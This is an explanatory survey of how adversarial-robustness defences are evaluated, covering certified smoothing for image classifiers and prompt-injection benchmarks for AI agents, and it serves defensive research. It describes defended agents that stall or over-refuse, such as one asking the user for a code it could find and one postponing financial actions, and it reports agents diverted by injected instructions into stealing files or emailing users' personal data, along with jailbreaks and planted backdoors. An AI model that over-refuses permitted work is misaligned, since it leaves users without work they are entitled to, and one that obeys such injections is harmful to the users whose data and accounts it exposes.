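Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Such a model learns to remove noise of many strengths, normally to generate images. They matched the smoothing noise to the corresponding stage of the diffusion process, had the model estimate the clean image in a single step, and passed the estimate to an ordinary classifier. The usual random, many-step process gave sharper images, but it often added details that belonged to another class.

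On CIFAR-10, they tried four classifiers with the same denoiser. These are the results at σ = 0.25, where "fine-tuned" means that the classifier had further training on denoised images:

| Classifier | Extra training images | Accuracy at radius 0 | Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | no | 83.8% | 55.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | yes | 88.1% | 63.0% |
| WideResNet-28-10, fine-tuned | no | 85.9% | 63.8% |
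| ViT-B/16, fine-tuned | yes | 91.2% | 65.5% |

Whether the method appears to beat its predecessors depends on the classifier. The best earlier result without extra data was 60.4%. The method scores 2.6 points higher with the ViT and 4.7 points lower with the WideResNet. After fine-tuning, the WideResNet also exceeds 60.4%, so the method can beat the earlier result without extra data.

The classifier with the highest ordinary accuracy does not always certify the most images. The ViT classifies 97.9% of clean images correctly and the WideResNet 95.2%. Yet the fine-tuned WideResNet certifies slightly more images at radius 0.5 than the ViT without fine-tuning, and at radius 0.75 it certifies 49.5%, the most of the four classifiers. To certify an image, a classifier needs to recognise denoised versions of it almost every time, and fine-tuning trains it to do this.

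The denoiser's training also affects accuracy. Carlini and colleagues tested two denoisers with the same ViT on images with noise of σ = 0.5. Accuracy on the denoised images was 60.1% with a denoiser they had trained only on noise of that strength, and 72.3% with one given standard diffusion training, which covers a wide range of strengths.

"(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!" reported 71.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5, 14 points above the best earlier result. But its classifier was BEiT-large, a transformer with 305 million parameters and 88.6% clean accuracy, while Cohen and colleagues had used a ResNet-50. The paper compares classifiers only on CIFAR-10, so it can't show how many of the 14 points come from BEiT.

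### Dividing a gain between method and classifier

The CIFAR-10 results rise by 9.8 points from the plain WideResNet to the fine-tuned ViT. If the ViT replaces the WideResNet before fine-tuning, the switch adds 7.3 points and fine-tuning adds 2.5. If fine-tuning comes first, it adds 8.1 points and the switch adds 1.7. Switching to the stronger classifier therefore accounts for 74% of the gain if it comes first and 17% if it comes second.

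Both figures are correct, because each compares two systems that Carlini and colleagues tested. The figures differ because the two changes partly solve the same problem. Denoised images look different from the photographs a classifier was trained on. This harms the ViT's performance less than the WideResNet's, and fine-tuning reduces the harm to either network, so whichever change comes second has less left to improve. Researchers can report the figures for both orders or average them, which here attributes 4.5 points to the classifier, but either approach requires results for all four combinations of network and fine-tuning.

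Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, provide three of the four for a newer method, FT-CADIS. It also fine-tunes the classifier on denoised images, but leaves out most of those that the classifier no longer recognises, since the denoiser may have turned them into something else. It then adds adversarial training on images whose denoised copies the classifier all recognises. The main score is the average certified radius, which counts wrong answers as zero. These are the CIFAR-10 results at σ = 0.5:

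| Method | Classifier | Average certified radius | Accuracy at radius 0 | Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 | Certified accuracy at radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, no fine-tuning | ResNet-110 | 0.669 | 75.0% | 50.2% | 30.9% |
| FT-CADIS | ResNet-110 | 0.754 | 68.8% | 53.9% | 38.3% |
| FT-CADIS | ViT-B/16 | 0.806 | 72.2% | 57.2% | 40.3% |

The average radius rises by 0.137. FT-CADIS adds 0.085 of this with the ResNet-110 held fixed. Replacing the ResNet-110 with the ViT, which has 50 times as many parameters and extra pretraining data, adds the other 0.052, or 38% of the increase. A reader who compared only the first and last rows would credit all 0.137 to FT-CADIS.

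This split applies only if the method is changed first. Calculating the split in the other order requires the older method's average radius with the ViT, which the comparison doesn't include. Carlini and colleagues' results offer a partial substitute, because Jang and colleagues used the same ViT and denoiser. At σ = 0.5, the older method with the ViT had 53.4% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. The ViT therefore adds 3.2 points of certified accuracy if it is changed first and 3.3 if it is changed second, so the order hardly matters here. This check is rough because Carlini and colleagues used the whole test set, while the table appears to come from a sample of 1,000 images.

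The two changes also improve the average in different ways. The ViT raises certified accuracy at every radius in the comparison. FT-CADIS raises it at larger radii but lowers accuracy at radius 0 by 6.2 points, so the method partly trades accuracy on unmodified images for protection against larger attacks.

All of the 0.137 gain is real protection, because a certificate holds against every attack within its radius, whether the method or the classifier made that certificate possible. But not all of the gain can be credited to the smoothing method. A team that must keep its ResNet-110 could expect to gain about 0.085 from FT-CADIS, while a team that already uses the ViT needs the missing comparison to know what it would gain.

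### What the average radius rewards

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that researchers should stop using this average. The radius grows very quickly as p approaches 1. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image increases its radius by about 0.7σ, as much as raising p from 0 to 0.76 on a hard one. Existing training methods improved the average while making models less accurate on hard images. Sun and colleagues got the highest average yet on CIFAR-10 by deliberately concentrating on easy images.

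A constant classifier, which gives every image the same label, can have a larger average certified radius than a classifier that is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every image. With two equally common classes, σ = 1 and 50 noisy copies per image, the constant classifier's average radius is 0.565 and the other's is 0.544. With 100 copies, the constant classifier is behind, at 0.750 to 0.756, but with 200 it leads again.

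Sun and colleagues reviewed 13 conference papers on smoothing and found that ten customised the base model and claimed a new best result. Seven of the ten based that claim on the average radius alone, without higher certified accuracy at every radius. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting how p is distributed across the test images, which shows the base classifier's accuracy in noise directly and lets readers work out certified accuracy at any radius.

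### Whether recent papers hold the classifier fixed

Several papers from 2025 hold the classifier fixed when comparing methods. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) used the same denoiser and classifier for their new method and its baselines. The method sets the noise level σ separately for each image, because small σ works better at small radii and large σ at large ones. One smoothed model selects σ and a second classifies the image, and the certificate covers only the radius within which both outputs are stable. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 15.6% higher, in relative terms, than with earlier methods that vary the noise. A stronger classifier can't explain that gain. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) likewise uses Carlini and colleagues' diffusion model and BEiT-large classifier for its ImageNet comparison.

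Comparing methods that use different classifiers can hide a gain as well as create an apparent one. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, used a ResNet-110 for every smoothing method on CIFAR-10. Their method fine-tunes the classifier on noise chosen to make the denoised images as misleading as possible. At radius 0.5 and the best σ for each method, it reached 62.8% certified accuracy, compared with 57.0% for ordinary fine-tuning and 45.2% for no fine-tuning. The method would have appeared to offer no improvement if they had compared it with the 63.0% that Carlini and colleagues published for the ViT without fine-tuning.

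Two papers can use the same architecture and still test different classifiers. Hedayatnia and colleagues and Jang and colleagues both tested Carlini and colleagues' method with a ResNet-110 and the same diffusion model at σ = 0.5. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 39.8% in the first paper and 50.2% in the second. The samples were small (500 images and apparently 1,000), but a 10-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The two networks probably differed in their training or in how the experimenters prepared the images. Training data can differ too. SmoothAdv, an older method in Hedayatnia and colleagues' table, scores 63.4% at this radius, and Carlini and colleagues list the same result as having used extra data.

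The average radii in the two papers aren't comparable either. Hedayatnia and colleagues report 0.804 for this model, well above Jang and colleagues' 0.669, although its certified accuracy is lower at every radius. The average radius should equal the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, which is only about 0.50 for Hedayatnia and colleagues' model. Dividing 0.50 by the model's accuracy of 62.0% at radius 0 gives roughly 0.80, so they seem to have left misclassified images out of the average.

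Certified accuracy can also change when the network stays exactly the same. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, compared statistical procedures for certifying a single noise-trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet. A more detailed formula for the radius uses the probabilities of the two most likely classes:

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

It can certify an answer even when p₁ is below one half, but the usual procedure must allow for errors in 1,000 estimates, one per class, which loosens each bound. Delattre and colleagues combined the unlikely classes, leaving three to five groups, and got good results at both small and large radii. Their procedure can prove more of the ResNet-50's robustness but doesn't increase it. Using more noisy copies has a similar effect. At σ = 0.25, the standard procedure can certify a radius of at most about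 0.95 with 100,000 copies and 0.80 with 10,000, even if the base classifier gets every copy right.

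## Language models and agents that fail at the attacker's task

A stronger base classifier usually improves a certified defence's score, but a stronger model can make an agent's score worse. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or an email account, to carry out a user's requests. Attackers usually want it to do something specific, such as send them a file. An agent that tries to obey but can't work out how to send the file still gets a low attack success rate.

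### The two stages of a successful attack

In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that a language model will read, such as a web page, an email or a shared document. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that language models work directly on text and have no formal way to tell instructions from data. A model asked to summarise an email may therefore obey an instruction inside it.

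The attack has to divert the agent, so that it adopts the attacker's goal, and the agent then has to complete that goal:

attack success rate = P(diverted) × P(completes the goal, given that it was diverted)

Suppose that two agents face the same attacks:

| Agent | Diverted | Completes the goal once diverted | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Stronger | 40% | 90% | 36% |

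The attacks divert the weaker agent twice as often, but its attack success rate is less than a quarter of the stronger agent's. If the weaker agent's developers switched to a model that was just as easy to divert but completed 90% of the attacker's goals it adopted, the agent's attack success rate would rise from 8% to 72%.

Although ordinary mistakes lower a classifier's robust accuracy, they can count as resistance when an agent is tested, so a defence can appear to work by making the agent less capable. If a defence halved the stronger agent's chance of completing any task it attempted, the attack success rate would fall from 36% to 18%, the same drop as if the defence had halved how often the agent was diverted to the attacker's task.

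### AgentDojo

Debenedetti and colleagues built one of the first benchmarks to test whether agents could do their work under attack. AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, a Slack messaging account, a travel agency and a bank. It combines 97 user tasks with a set of attacker goals to make 629 test cases, and reports three measures:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
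- Utility under attack is the share of test cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- The targeted attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal.

In 2024 tests by Debenedetti and colleagues, no model completed more than 66% of the user tasks even without an attack, and the more capable models tended to be easier to attack. The researchers thought the second result might not be surprising, because models with low utility often fail to carry out the attacker's goal even when the injection has worked. One goal required the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal information to the attacker. GPT-4o often did one of the two but never both, so its attack success rate for that goal was 0%.

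A low completion rate can also be the intended effect of a defence. In one defence that Debenedetti and colleagues tested, the agent chooses the tools it needs before it reads any untrusted material. If the user wants a summary of some emails, the agent keeps the tool for reading email and gives up the one for sending it. An injection may still divert the agent, but the agent can no longer send anything to the attacker. The defence lowered the attack success rate against GPT-4o to 7.5%. It is a real defence because it removes an ability that the attacker needs and the user doesn't. It couldn't help in 17% of the test cases, because the tools needed for the user's task were also enough for the attack.

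### Partial success on the web

Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *WASP*, measured the two stages separately. They tested web agents on copies of Reddit and of GitLab, a site where programmers share code. A language model read each agent's reasoning and actions and judged whether the attack had diverted it, and a program checked whether the agent had completed the attacker's goal. These are some of the results from 84 test cases:

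| Model | Protection | Diverted | Completed attacker's goal | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | none | 32.1% | 1.2% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o | warning in its instructions | 16.7% | 0% | 86.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | trained to give web content low priority | 53.6% | 0% | 29.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | none | 53.6% | 3.6% | 60.7% |
| o1, first set-up | trained to give web content low priority | 85.7% | 16.7% | 70.2% |
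| o1, second set-up | trained to give web content low priority | 58.3% | 15.5% | 66.7% |

Attacks partially succeeded in up to 86% of cases, but even o1, the most capable of these agents, completed the attacker's goal in no more than 17%. *WASP* calls this "security by incompetence". GPT-4o-mini had an attack success rate of zero, even though attacks diverted it more than half the time and it completed fewer than a third of the users' tasks while under attack.

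Completed attacks were too rare to show much about the protections. With the warning, GPT-4o's completed attacks fell from one to zero, which could easily be chance, but its diversions also fell from 27 to 14. The two o1 set-ups differed only in which type of message described the agent's abilities. One had 23 fewer diversions than the other but only one fewer completed attack.

Utility under attack doesn't show whether these agents could have achieved the attackers' goals, because Evtimov and colleagues deliberately chose easy user tasks, such as adding a comment to a post. Without any attack, GPT-4o in its best set-up completed only 19% of ordinary tasks from the same two sites. Most of the attackers' goals also took several steps. The team examined some of GPT-4o's runs by hand and found that a diverted agent sometimes went back to the user's task and often clicked on something irrelevant.

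### Computer-use agents and the loss of accidental protection

Computer-use agents operate a whole desktop with mouse and keyboard. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) recorded how often such agents attempted the attacker's goal and how often they achieved it. The main test ran each case three times and counted an attempt or a success if it occurred in any run. GPT-4o attempted the goal in 92.5% of cases and achieved it in 66.2%. The gap was largest when the attacker wanted the agent to steal a file and post its contents on a forum. GPT-4o attempted this in 88.3% of cases and never succeeded.

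An agent may also fail to reach the page that contains the injection. Liao and colleagues therefore started their main test with that page already open. In 50 cases chosen because attacks had worked especially well, attacks on Claude Sonnet 3.7 succeeded 100% of the time when the agent started on that page and 50% of the time when it had to find the page itself.

They also inspected the outcomes of these longer runs by hand. In the table below, the diverted agents are those that completed the attacker's goal or tried to and failed:

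| Agent | Reached the injection | Diverted after reaching it | Completed the goal once diverted | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 35 of 50 | 32 of 35 | 25 of 32 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 39 of 50 | 30 of 39 | 24 of 30 | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 of 46 | 39 of 44 | 38 of 39 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 25 of 25 | 50% |

Attacks diverted about nine in ten of the runs that reached the injection, for both Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.5. The attack success rate was 50% for Sonnet 3.7 and 83% for Opus 4.5 because Opus 4.5 was better at finding the page with the injection and completing the attacker's task. Attack success alone therefore makes Opus 4.5 look much less secure than Sonnet 3.7.

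Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.6 have the same attack success rate for different reasons. Of the 25 failed attacks on Sonnet 3.7, 22 failed because the agent never reached the injection or couldn't complete the attacker's goal. Such failures protected earlier models by accident, but all 25 failed attacks on Opus 4.6 failed because the model recognised the injection and kept to the user's task.

### The 2026 competition

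*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that the strongest models were not always the easiest to attack, so capability alone did not determine the result. In a public competition, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Across 13 models, attack success had a correlation of −0.31 with scores on a test of expert-level science questions, so the more capable models tended to be slightly harder to attack. The correlation was not statistically significant, and with so few models, the data are compatible with anything from a strong negative correlation to a weak positive one. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, but their attack success rates were 8.5% and 4.8%. All three Claude models had rates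 of 1.3% or less. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its raw capability.

The competition's design may explain why its results differ from the earlier ones. Each scenario began with a prepared conversation that led directly to the injection, so every agent encountered it. The harmful action was also closely related to what the agent was already doing. An agent sorting a user's email, for example, might have to mark a message about a contract deadline as read. Almost any agent that adopted such a goal could probably achieve it, so the competition mostly measured whether agents could be diverted. WASP's goals took more steps, which gave weaker agents more chances to fail.

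To succeed in the competition, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action without revealing it in its final reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about half of these also met the requirements for the reply. Opus 4.5 took it in roughly 2% of attempts, and about a quarter of these met the requirements. The attack success rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro is therefore about eight times that for Opus 4.5 if only the action counts, but seventeen times on the official score.

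These rates are also low because they are calculated over every attempt, including unsuccessful experiments, unlike the other rates in this section. Participants still found at least one successful attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

### Current models on AgentDojo

*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models on 130 AgentDojo cases and counted an attack as successful if any of seven fixed injections worked. The third column also counts attempts in which the agent used the tool the attacker wanted but got the details wrong, such as the account number for a transfer.

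| Model | Attack success | Including failed attempts | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 92.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 14.6% | 14.6% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 29.2% | 32.3% | 71.4% |
| Grok 4.3 | 32.3% | 32.3% | 87.1% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 50.8% | 50.8% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 60.8% | 61.5% | 88.8% |
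| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.1% | 86.2% | 77.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 90.0% | 95.4% | 63.8% |

The two models with the highest utility also have the lowest attack success rates, so inability can't explain those low rates. Counting failed attempts as well as successful ones adds at most 5.4 points to any model's score, which suggests that current models rarely fail at AgentDojo's attack goals once they start on them. GPT-5.4 nano's result is harder to interpret because attacks succeed half as often against it as against GPT-5.4 mini, but it also completes far fewer user tasks. It may resist attacks better, or it may lose track of the attacker's goal before it uses any tool, which neither score would count.

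A model can have a near-zero attack success rate against fixed injections and still be insecure. When the team pooled all the injections that human and automated attackers had developed for the banking tasks, attack success was 14.3% for Opus 4.7, 19.0% for GPT-5.5 and 97.6% for Haiku 4.5. Attack success also depends on the attacker's goal. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and found success rates of 0% to 2.2% for AgentDojo's usual goals and 3.4% to 16.4% when the goal was a wrong action close to the user's own task.

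*BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested web agents with attacks that adapted to each agent's responses. Some attacks only had to change the agent's answer, while others had to make it change something in an application. Success rates against Sonnet 5 were 40.6% for answer changes and 7.9% for application changes. Against Kimi K2, an older model, they were 97.0% and 91.4%. Since Kimi K2 could make nearly all of the application changes, they were probably not too difficult for Sonnet 5, so its low rate looks like real resistance.

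*RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker et al., 2026) reports a likely case of a weak model that appears safe. On AgentDojo, without any defence, Gemma-4-12B had a benign utility of 84.5% and an attack success rate of 39.5%. Nemotron-3-Nano-30B had a benign utility of only 48.5% and an attack success rate of 11.7%. On InjecAgent, a simpler test that gives the model a single tool result and requires little planning, attacks succeeded against Nemotron in 26.7% of cases and against Gemma in 1.0%. The two tests use different injections, which could also explain the reversal, but we would expect this pattern if Nemotron were easy to divert and bad at tasks with many steps.

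Greater capability can still make an agent more dangerous. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) tested models controlling robot arms and found attack success rates of 91.4% for GPT-6-Sol and 80.0% for GPT-6.1-Terra. The paper attributes the gap to the more capable agent's ability to finish harmful tasks. No model refused any task, which fits that explanation. These rates include harmful requests made directly by the user, but for prompt injection alone, the rates were still between 81.8% and 90.9% in all five settings tested.

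### Refusals and unfinished work

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, and so does a model that can't do anything. The survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that simple benchmarks create a "false sense of security" because a defence can lower attack success by refusing indiscriminately. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends reporting task performance together with attack outcomes. Any test of a defence should therefore include harmless requests, some of which should resemble attacks or depend on instructions from a third party.

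An agent can also avoid attacks by doing less, without refusing outright. Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of zero under AgentDojo's default instructions. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues read its transcripts and found that it often put off financial actions if the details were incomplete. They then told it that it had enough information and should act without asking for clarification. The results reported above for Haiku 4.5 were measured with this instruction.

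Scoring rules can hide the same problem. *Heads of Security* (2026) counts an agent as failing both the user's task and the attacker's if it exceeds a limit on the amount of text it processes. The rule is reasonable, but a defence that only made an agent long-winded would lower its attack success rate, and the user's failed tasks would be the only sign that the agent had not become more robust.

A defence may make an agent less useful under attack even if its benign utility doesn't change. Dhouib and colleagues tested PromptGuard 2, a filter for detecting injections, with Gemma on AgentDojo. With the filter, attack success fell from 39.5% to 16.1% and benign utility stayed at 84.5%. But utility under attack fell from 64.0% to 42.9%, so users under attack got less of their work done.

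Other defences make an agent distrust useful instructions. In one of Dhouib and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to change a password and to complete the task without further help. The undefended model finds the verification code with its tools and changes the password. The defended model stops and asks the user for the code. Training had repeatedly penalised it for following an attacker's instructions in tool results, but had given it little practice in following legitimate ones.

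AgentDojo is poorly suited to finding this fault. *AgentDyn* (2026) points out that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan as it goes, and that benchmarks rarely include helpful instructions from third parties, which AgentDyn does include. Dhouib and colleagues found that SecAlign++, a defence that trains a model to prefer the user's task over injected instructions, lowered Gemma's benign utility by 7 points on AgentDojo and by 16 on AgentDyn.

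They define the ideal defence by comparing it with the undefended model:

behaviour of the defended model with the injection ≡ behaviour of the undefended model without it

Here "behaviour" means how often the agent completes the user's task, the attacker's goal, both or neither. An ideal defence for Gemma would therefore have a utility under attack of 84.5% on AgentDojo, the same as the undefended model's benign utility. An agent that refused everything would score zero. Dhouib and colleagues' defence, RAISED, trains the model towards this ideal and reached 80.5%, while SecAlign++ reached 74.8%. Both had attack success rates of about 1%, so attack success rate alone can't distinguish them.

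Models can also lose ability under a jailbreak, an attack that gets a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that jailbroken answers can be much less accurate than the same model's ordinary answers, and that more capable models were no less affected. Research from 2026 found instead that the loss shrinks as models become more capable. If the later result holds, poor answers will offer less protection against misuse as models improve.

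### How to separate resistance from inability

The most direct remedy is to score whether an injection diverts the agent separately from whether the agent completes the attacker's task, as WASP and RedTeamCUA do. Completion is easier to measure, because a program can check whether a file was deleted or money was transferred. Measuring diversion usually requires someone to interpret the agent's actions, and both benchmarks used GPT-4o for this. Debenedetti and colleagues warn that an injection good enough to fool the agent might also fool a language model acting as the judge, so researchers should check a sample of the judgements by hand.

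A second remedy is to use attacker goals that the undefended agent can complete when a user asks for them directly. Evtimov and colleagues checked that each of their goals was possible on the websites, but a possible goal can still be too hard for a particular agent. Researchers can give the undefended agent each goal several times as an ordinary request and keep the goals it completes reliably. If the agent refuses a request because it is harmful, they can substitute a harmless one with the same steps, such as a transfer to the user's own savings account. Nikolić and colleagues used a similar filter in part of their study, keeping a question only if the model could answer a harmless version of it.

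Direct requests also give a rough estimate of diversion when nobody has measured it:

estimated diversion = attack success rate / completion rate when asked directly

If the weaker agent in the first example completes 10% of the attacker's goals when asked directly, its 8% attack success rate implies that attacks divert it about 80% of the time. The true figure may be higher, because an agent may do worse with two competing goals than with a single clear request.

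The defended agent should be tested with the same direct requests, since the defence may have damaged its abilities. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues ran a similar check on their own defence, which converts untrusted text into an image before the model reads it. Models are less likely to follow instructions in images, but they might also misread them. In a separate test, six models followed nearly all harmless instructions shown as images when nothing else competed with them. For GPT-5.4 mini on AgentDojo, the defence reduced attack success by 21.5 points, or by 20.0 points when failed attempts also counted, so failed attempts explain little of the benefit. The defence did reduce ability on tasks where every character matters. GPT-5.4 mini's success rate on a set of programming tasks without attacks fell from 66% to 56%.

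Choosing easy goals can make a test unrealistic. Evtimov and colleagues criticise tests in which the attacker only tries to make the agent print a certain phrase, because it is unclear what harm that does. The competition's goals are a better example to follow because they often required only a simple action but had real consequences for the user.

A test limited to achievable goals also leaves out attacks that a better agent could complete later. GPT-4o never posted a stolen file on the forum, so a strict filter would remove that goal, even though the agent attempted it in most cases. Such goals should stay in the diversion score, and researchers should repeat the direct requests whenever the agent gets a new model.

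## How to design a comparison that isolates the defence

Asking an agent to carry out the attacker's goal directly helps to separate resistance from inability. Comparisons of classifiers need similar controls, because a defended model usually differs from its baseline in several ways at once. Researchers can isolate the defence by working in this order:

1. State what the attacker wants, knows and may change.
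2. Give the standard model, the older defence and the new one the same data, computation and tuning effort.
3. Train a control that includes every change made to the new system except the defence.
4. Repeat the comparison on at least two familiar architectures.
5. Attack every model with strong standard attacks, and each defended model with an attack designed for it.
6. Report accuracy on clean images, in random noise (which can give early warning of masked gradients) and under attack.
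7. Compare models at equal clean accuracy, or along whole trade-off curves.

### Fixing the attacker

Carlini and colleagues argue that nobody can prove a defence's claims wrong without a threat model, their term for the description of the attacker. If designers claim robustness to changes of up to 8/255 per colour value, an attack that uses larger changes doesn't disprove that claim.

The attacker should know how the defence works. Carlini and colleagues let the defender keep a secret only if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't work it out by querying the model. The defender may therefore hide random numbers generated anew for each input, but not a fixed vector added to every output, because an attacker could find the vector by comparing the outputs with the expected ones.

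Every model should face an attacker with the same capabilities, but the attacks can differ, since one that works well on one model may fail on another. Researchers should run several attacks on each model and count an image as correctly classified only if the model gets it right under all of them, as AutoAttack does. If a model keeps 60% accuracy under each of two attacks, but they fool it on different images, its accuracy against an attacker who can use both may be as low as 20%.

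### Equal data, computation and tuning

Comparing a new defence with a standard model shows how much it reduces clean accuracy, and comparing it with an older defence shows whether it is an improvement. Papers often leave out the standard model because, as Bunzel explains, their readers think of earlier defences as the natural baseline.

*SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, recommends either leaving every defence at its default settings or tuning them all with the same effort. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that an attacker plants during training, and these defences try to remove it. *SORA* (2026), which introduces a fast adversarial training method, reports spending at least as much time tuning many of the baselines as tuning its own method. But time is a rough measure of effort, because a slow method gets fewer trials in the same time. Readers can judge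 the effort better if a paper gives the number of trials and the range of settings for each method. Researchers should choose the settings by accuracy under attack on held-out images, not by clean accuracy.

### A control with everything except the defence

Carlini and colleagues recommend removing the defence, keeping any other changes the designer made, and attacking the resulting model. If it still looks robust, those other changes are probably interfering with the attack. The same model is also the right baseline for measuring what the defence adds.

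*TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) shows how a single training setting can reverse a result. It studies BackdoorBench, a benchmark that trains a model on poisoned images, applies a backdoor defence and records the change in clean accuracy. For three of the benchmark's 16 attacks, training ended after 100 passes through the data, just when the learning rate was first due to fall. These models therefore had unusually low clean accuracy before the defence. Some defences train the model further, which raised its clean accuracy and made those defences appear beneficial rather than harmful on this measure.

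As a control, Xu and colleagues trained a twin of each poisoned model with at most ten poisoned images, too few to plant a working backdoor, and applied the same defences to it. They then swapped the learning-rate schedules of two attacks. The table shows the average change in the twins' clean accuracy under three defences:

| Attack | Learning rate never reduced | Learning rate gradually reduced |
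|---|---|---|
| WaNet | +1.84 points | −0.78 points |
| BadNets | +2.08 points | −0.50 points |

The defences raised accuracy with one schedule and lowered it with the other, whichever attack the set-up came from. The gains can't come from removing a backdoor, because the twins didn't have one.

### A two-by-two example

Suppose that the designers of a new defence also adopt a better training recipe. They train four models and measure robust accuracy (the numbers are invented):

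| | Without the defence | With the defence | Added by the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old recipe | 45% | 48% | 3 points |
| New recipe | 50% | 52% | 2 points |
| Added by the new recipe | 5 points | 4 points | |

If the designers published only the 45% and the 52%, they would report a gain of 7 points. The defence accounts for 3 of those points if they add it before changing the recipe, and 2 if they add it afterwards. The new recipe accounts for the other 4 or 5.

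Separately, the two changes add 3 and 5 points, but together they add 7 instead of 8. The overlap is

52 − 50 − 48 + 45 = −1 point

The defence and the recipe may partly fix the same problem, such as robust overfitting. The overlap may also be due to chance. It is calculated from four measurements, so if their random errors are independent and equally large, its error is twice that of a single measurement.

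Someone who would use the new recipe anyway should expect the defence to add 2 points. The designers can work this out from the second row of the table alone.

Testing every combination of changes doubles the number of models with each added change, so three changes require eight models and five require 32. Removing one change at a time from the finished system requires only six models for five changes. This shows what each change adds to the finished system, but not what it would do alone.

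### Two limits on a useful defence

A defence can beat its control and still not be worth using. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) sets two limits for models that classify rows of data, such as payments or loan applications.

One lower limit is the robustness of a model trained without any defence. If the defended model is no more robust than that, the defence has no purpose, because the undefended model is normally at least as accurate on ordinary inputs.

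The other limit is the accuracy of a model that can't use any feature the attacker can change. The experimenters set these features to zero in training and testing, so attacks have no effect and the model's robust accuracy equals its clean accuracy. A defence with lower clean accuracy than this model is worse both with and without an attack.

| Task | Features the attacker can change | Undefended model | Masked model | Random baseline |
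|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting Twitter bots | account age, likes and retweets | 77.5% | 77.3% | 56.6% |
| Detecting payment fraud | card type, email domain and device type | 75.5% | 68.5% | 50.0% |
| Predicting loan repayment | 28 of 33 features | 68.0% | 55.6% | 50.1% |

On the Twitter task, ignoring the attackable features lowers accuracy by only 0.2 points, so Kireev and colleagues didn't test their defences on it. On payment fraud, training against an attacker with a large budget reduced accuracy so much that the masked model, which ignores the attackable features, became the better choice.

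Even a defence that passes both tests may be the wrong choice. Suppose a fraud detector has 72% accuracy on clean payments and 60% under attack. If attackers alter a fraction p of the payments, its overall accuracy is (72 − 12p)%, while the masked model's stays at 68.5%. The masked model is better once attackers alter more than about 29% of payments.

The masked model is less useful for images, because an attacker can usually change every pixel, and a model with every pixel masked can only give the same answer each time. For an agent, the masked model is a version that never reads untrusted material. If that version completes almost as many of the user's tasks as the full agent, there is little to gain from a more elaborate defence.

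### Comparing at equal clean accuracy

A single score can't fairly rank two of the methods in Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 results. PGD training with weight averaging reached 82.36% accuracy on clean images and 50.49% under AutoAttack, while GAT, a faster method, reached 85.10% and 49.15%. GAT classifies more images correctly overall unless attackers alter more than about 67% of them.

To compare the methods at equal clean accuracy, researchers can train PGD models with smaller attack budgets until one reaches about 85%, then compare its robust accuracy with GAT's. A fuller test trains each method at several settings and plots clean accuracy against robust accuracy. If one method's curve is above the other's throughout, that method is better in the range tested. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how much clean accuracy the user will give up. The final comparison should use images that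 were not used to choose the settings.

### Sampling error

Two equally robust models will usually get slightly different scores on a finite test set. The standard error of a robust accuracy R measured on N images is

√( R(1 − R) / N )

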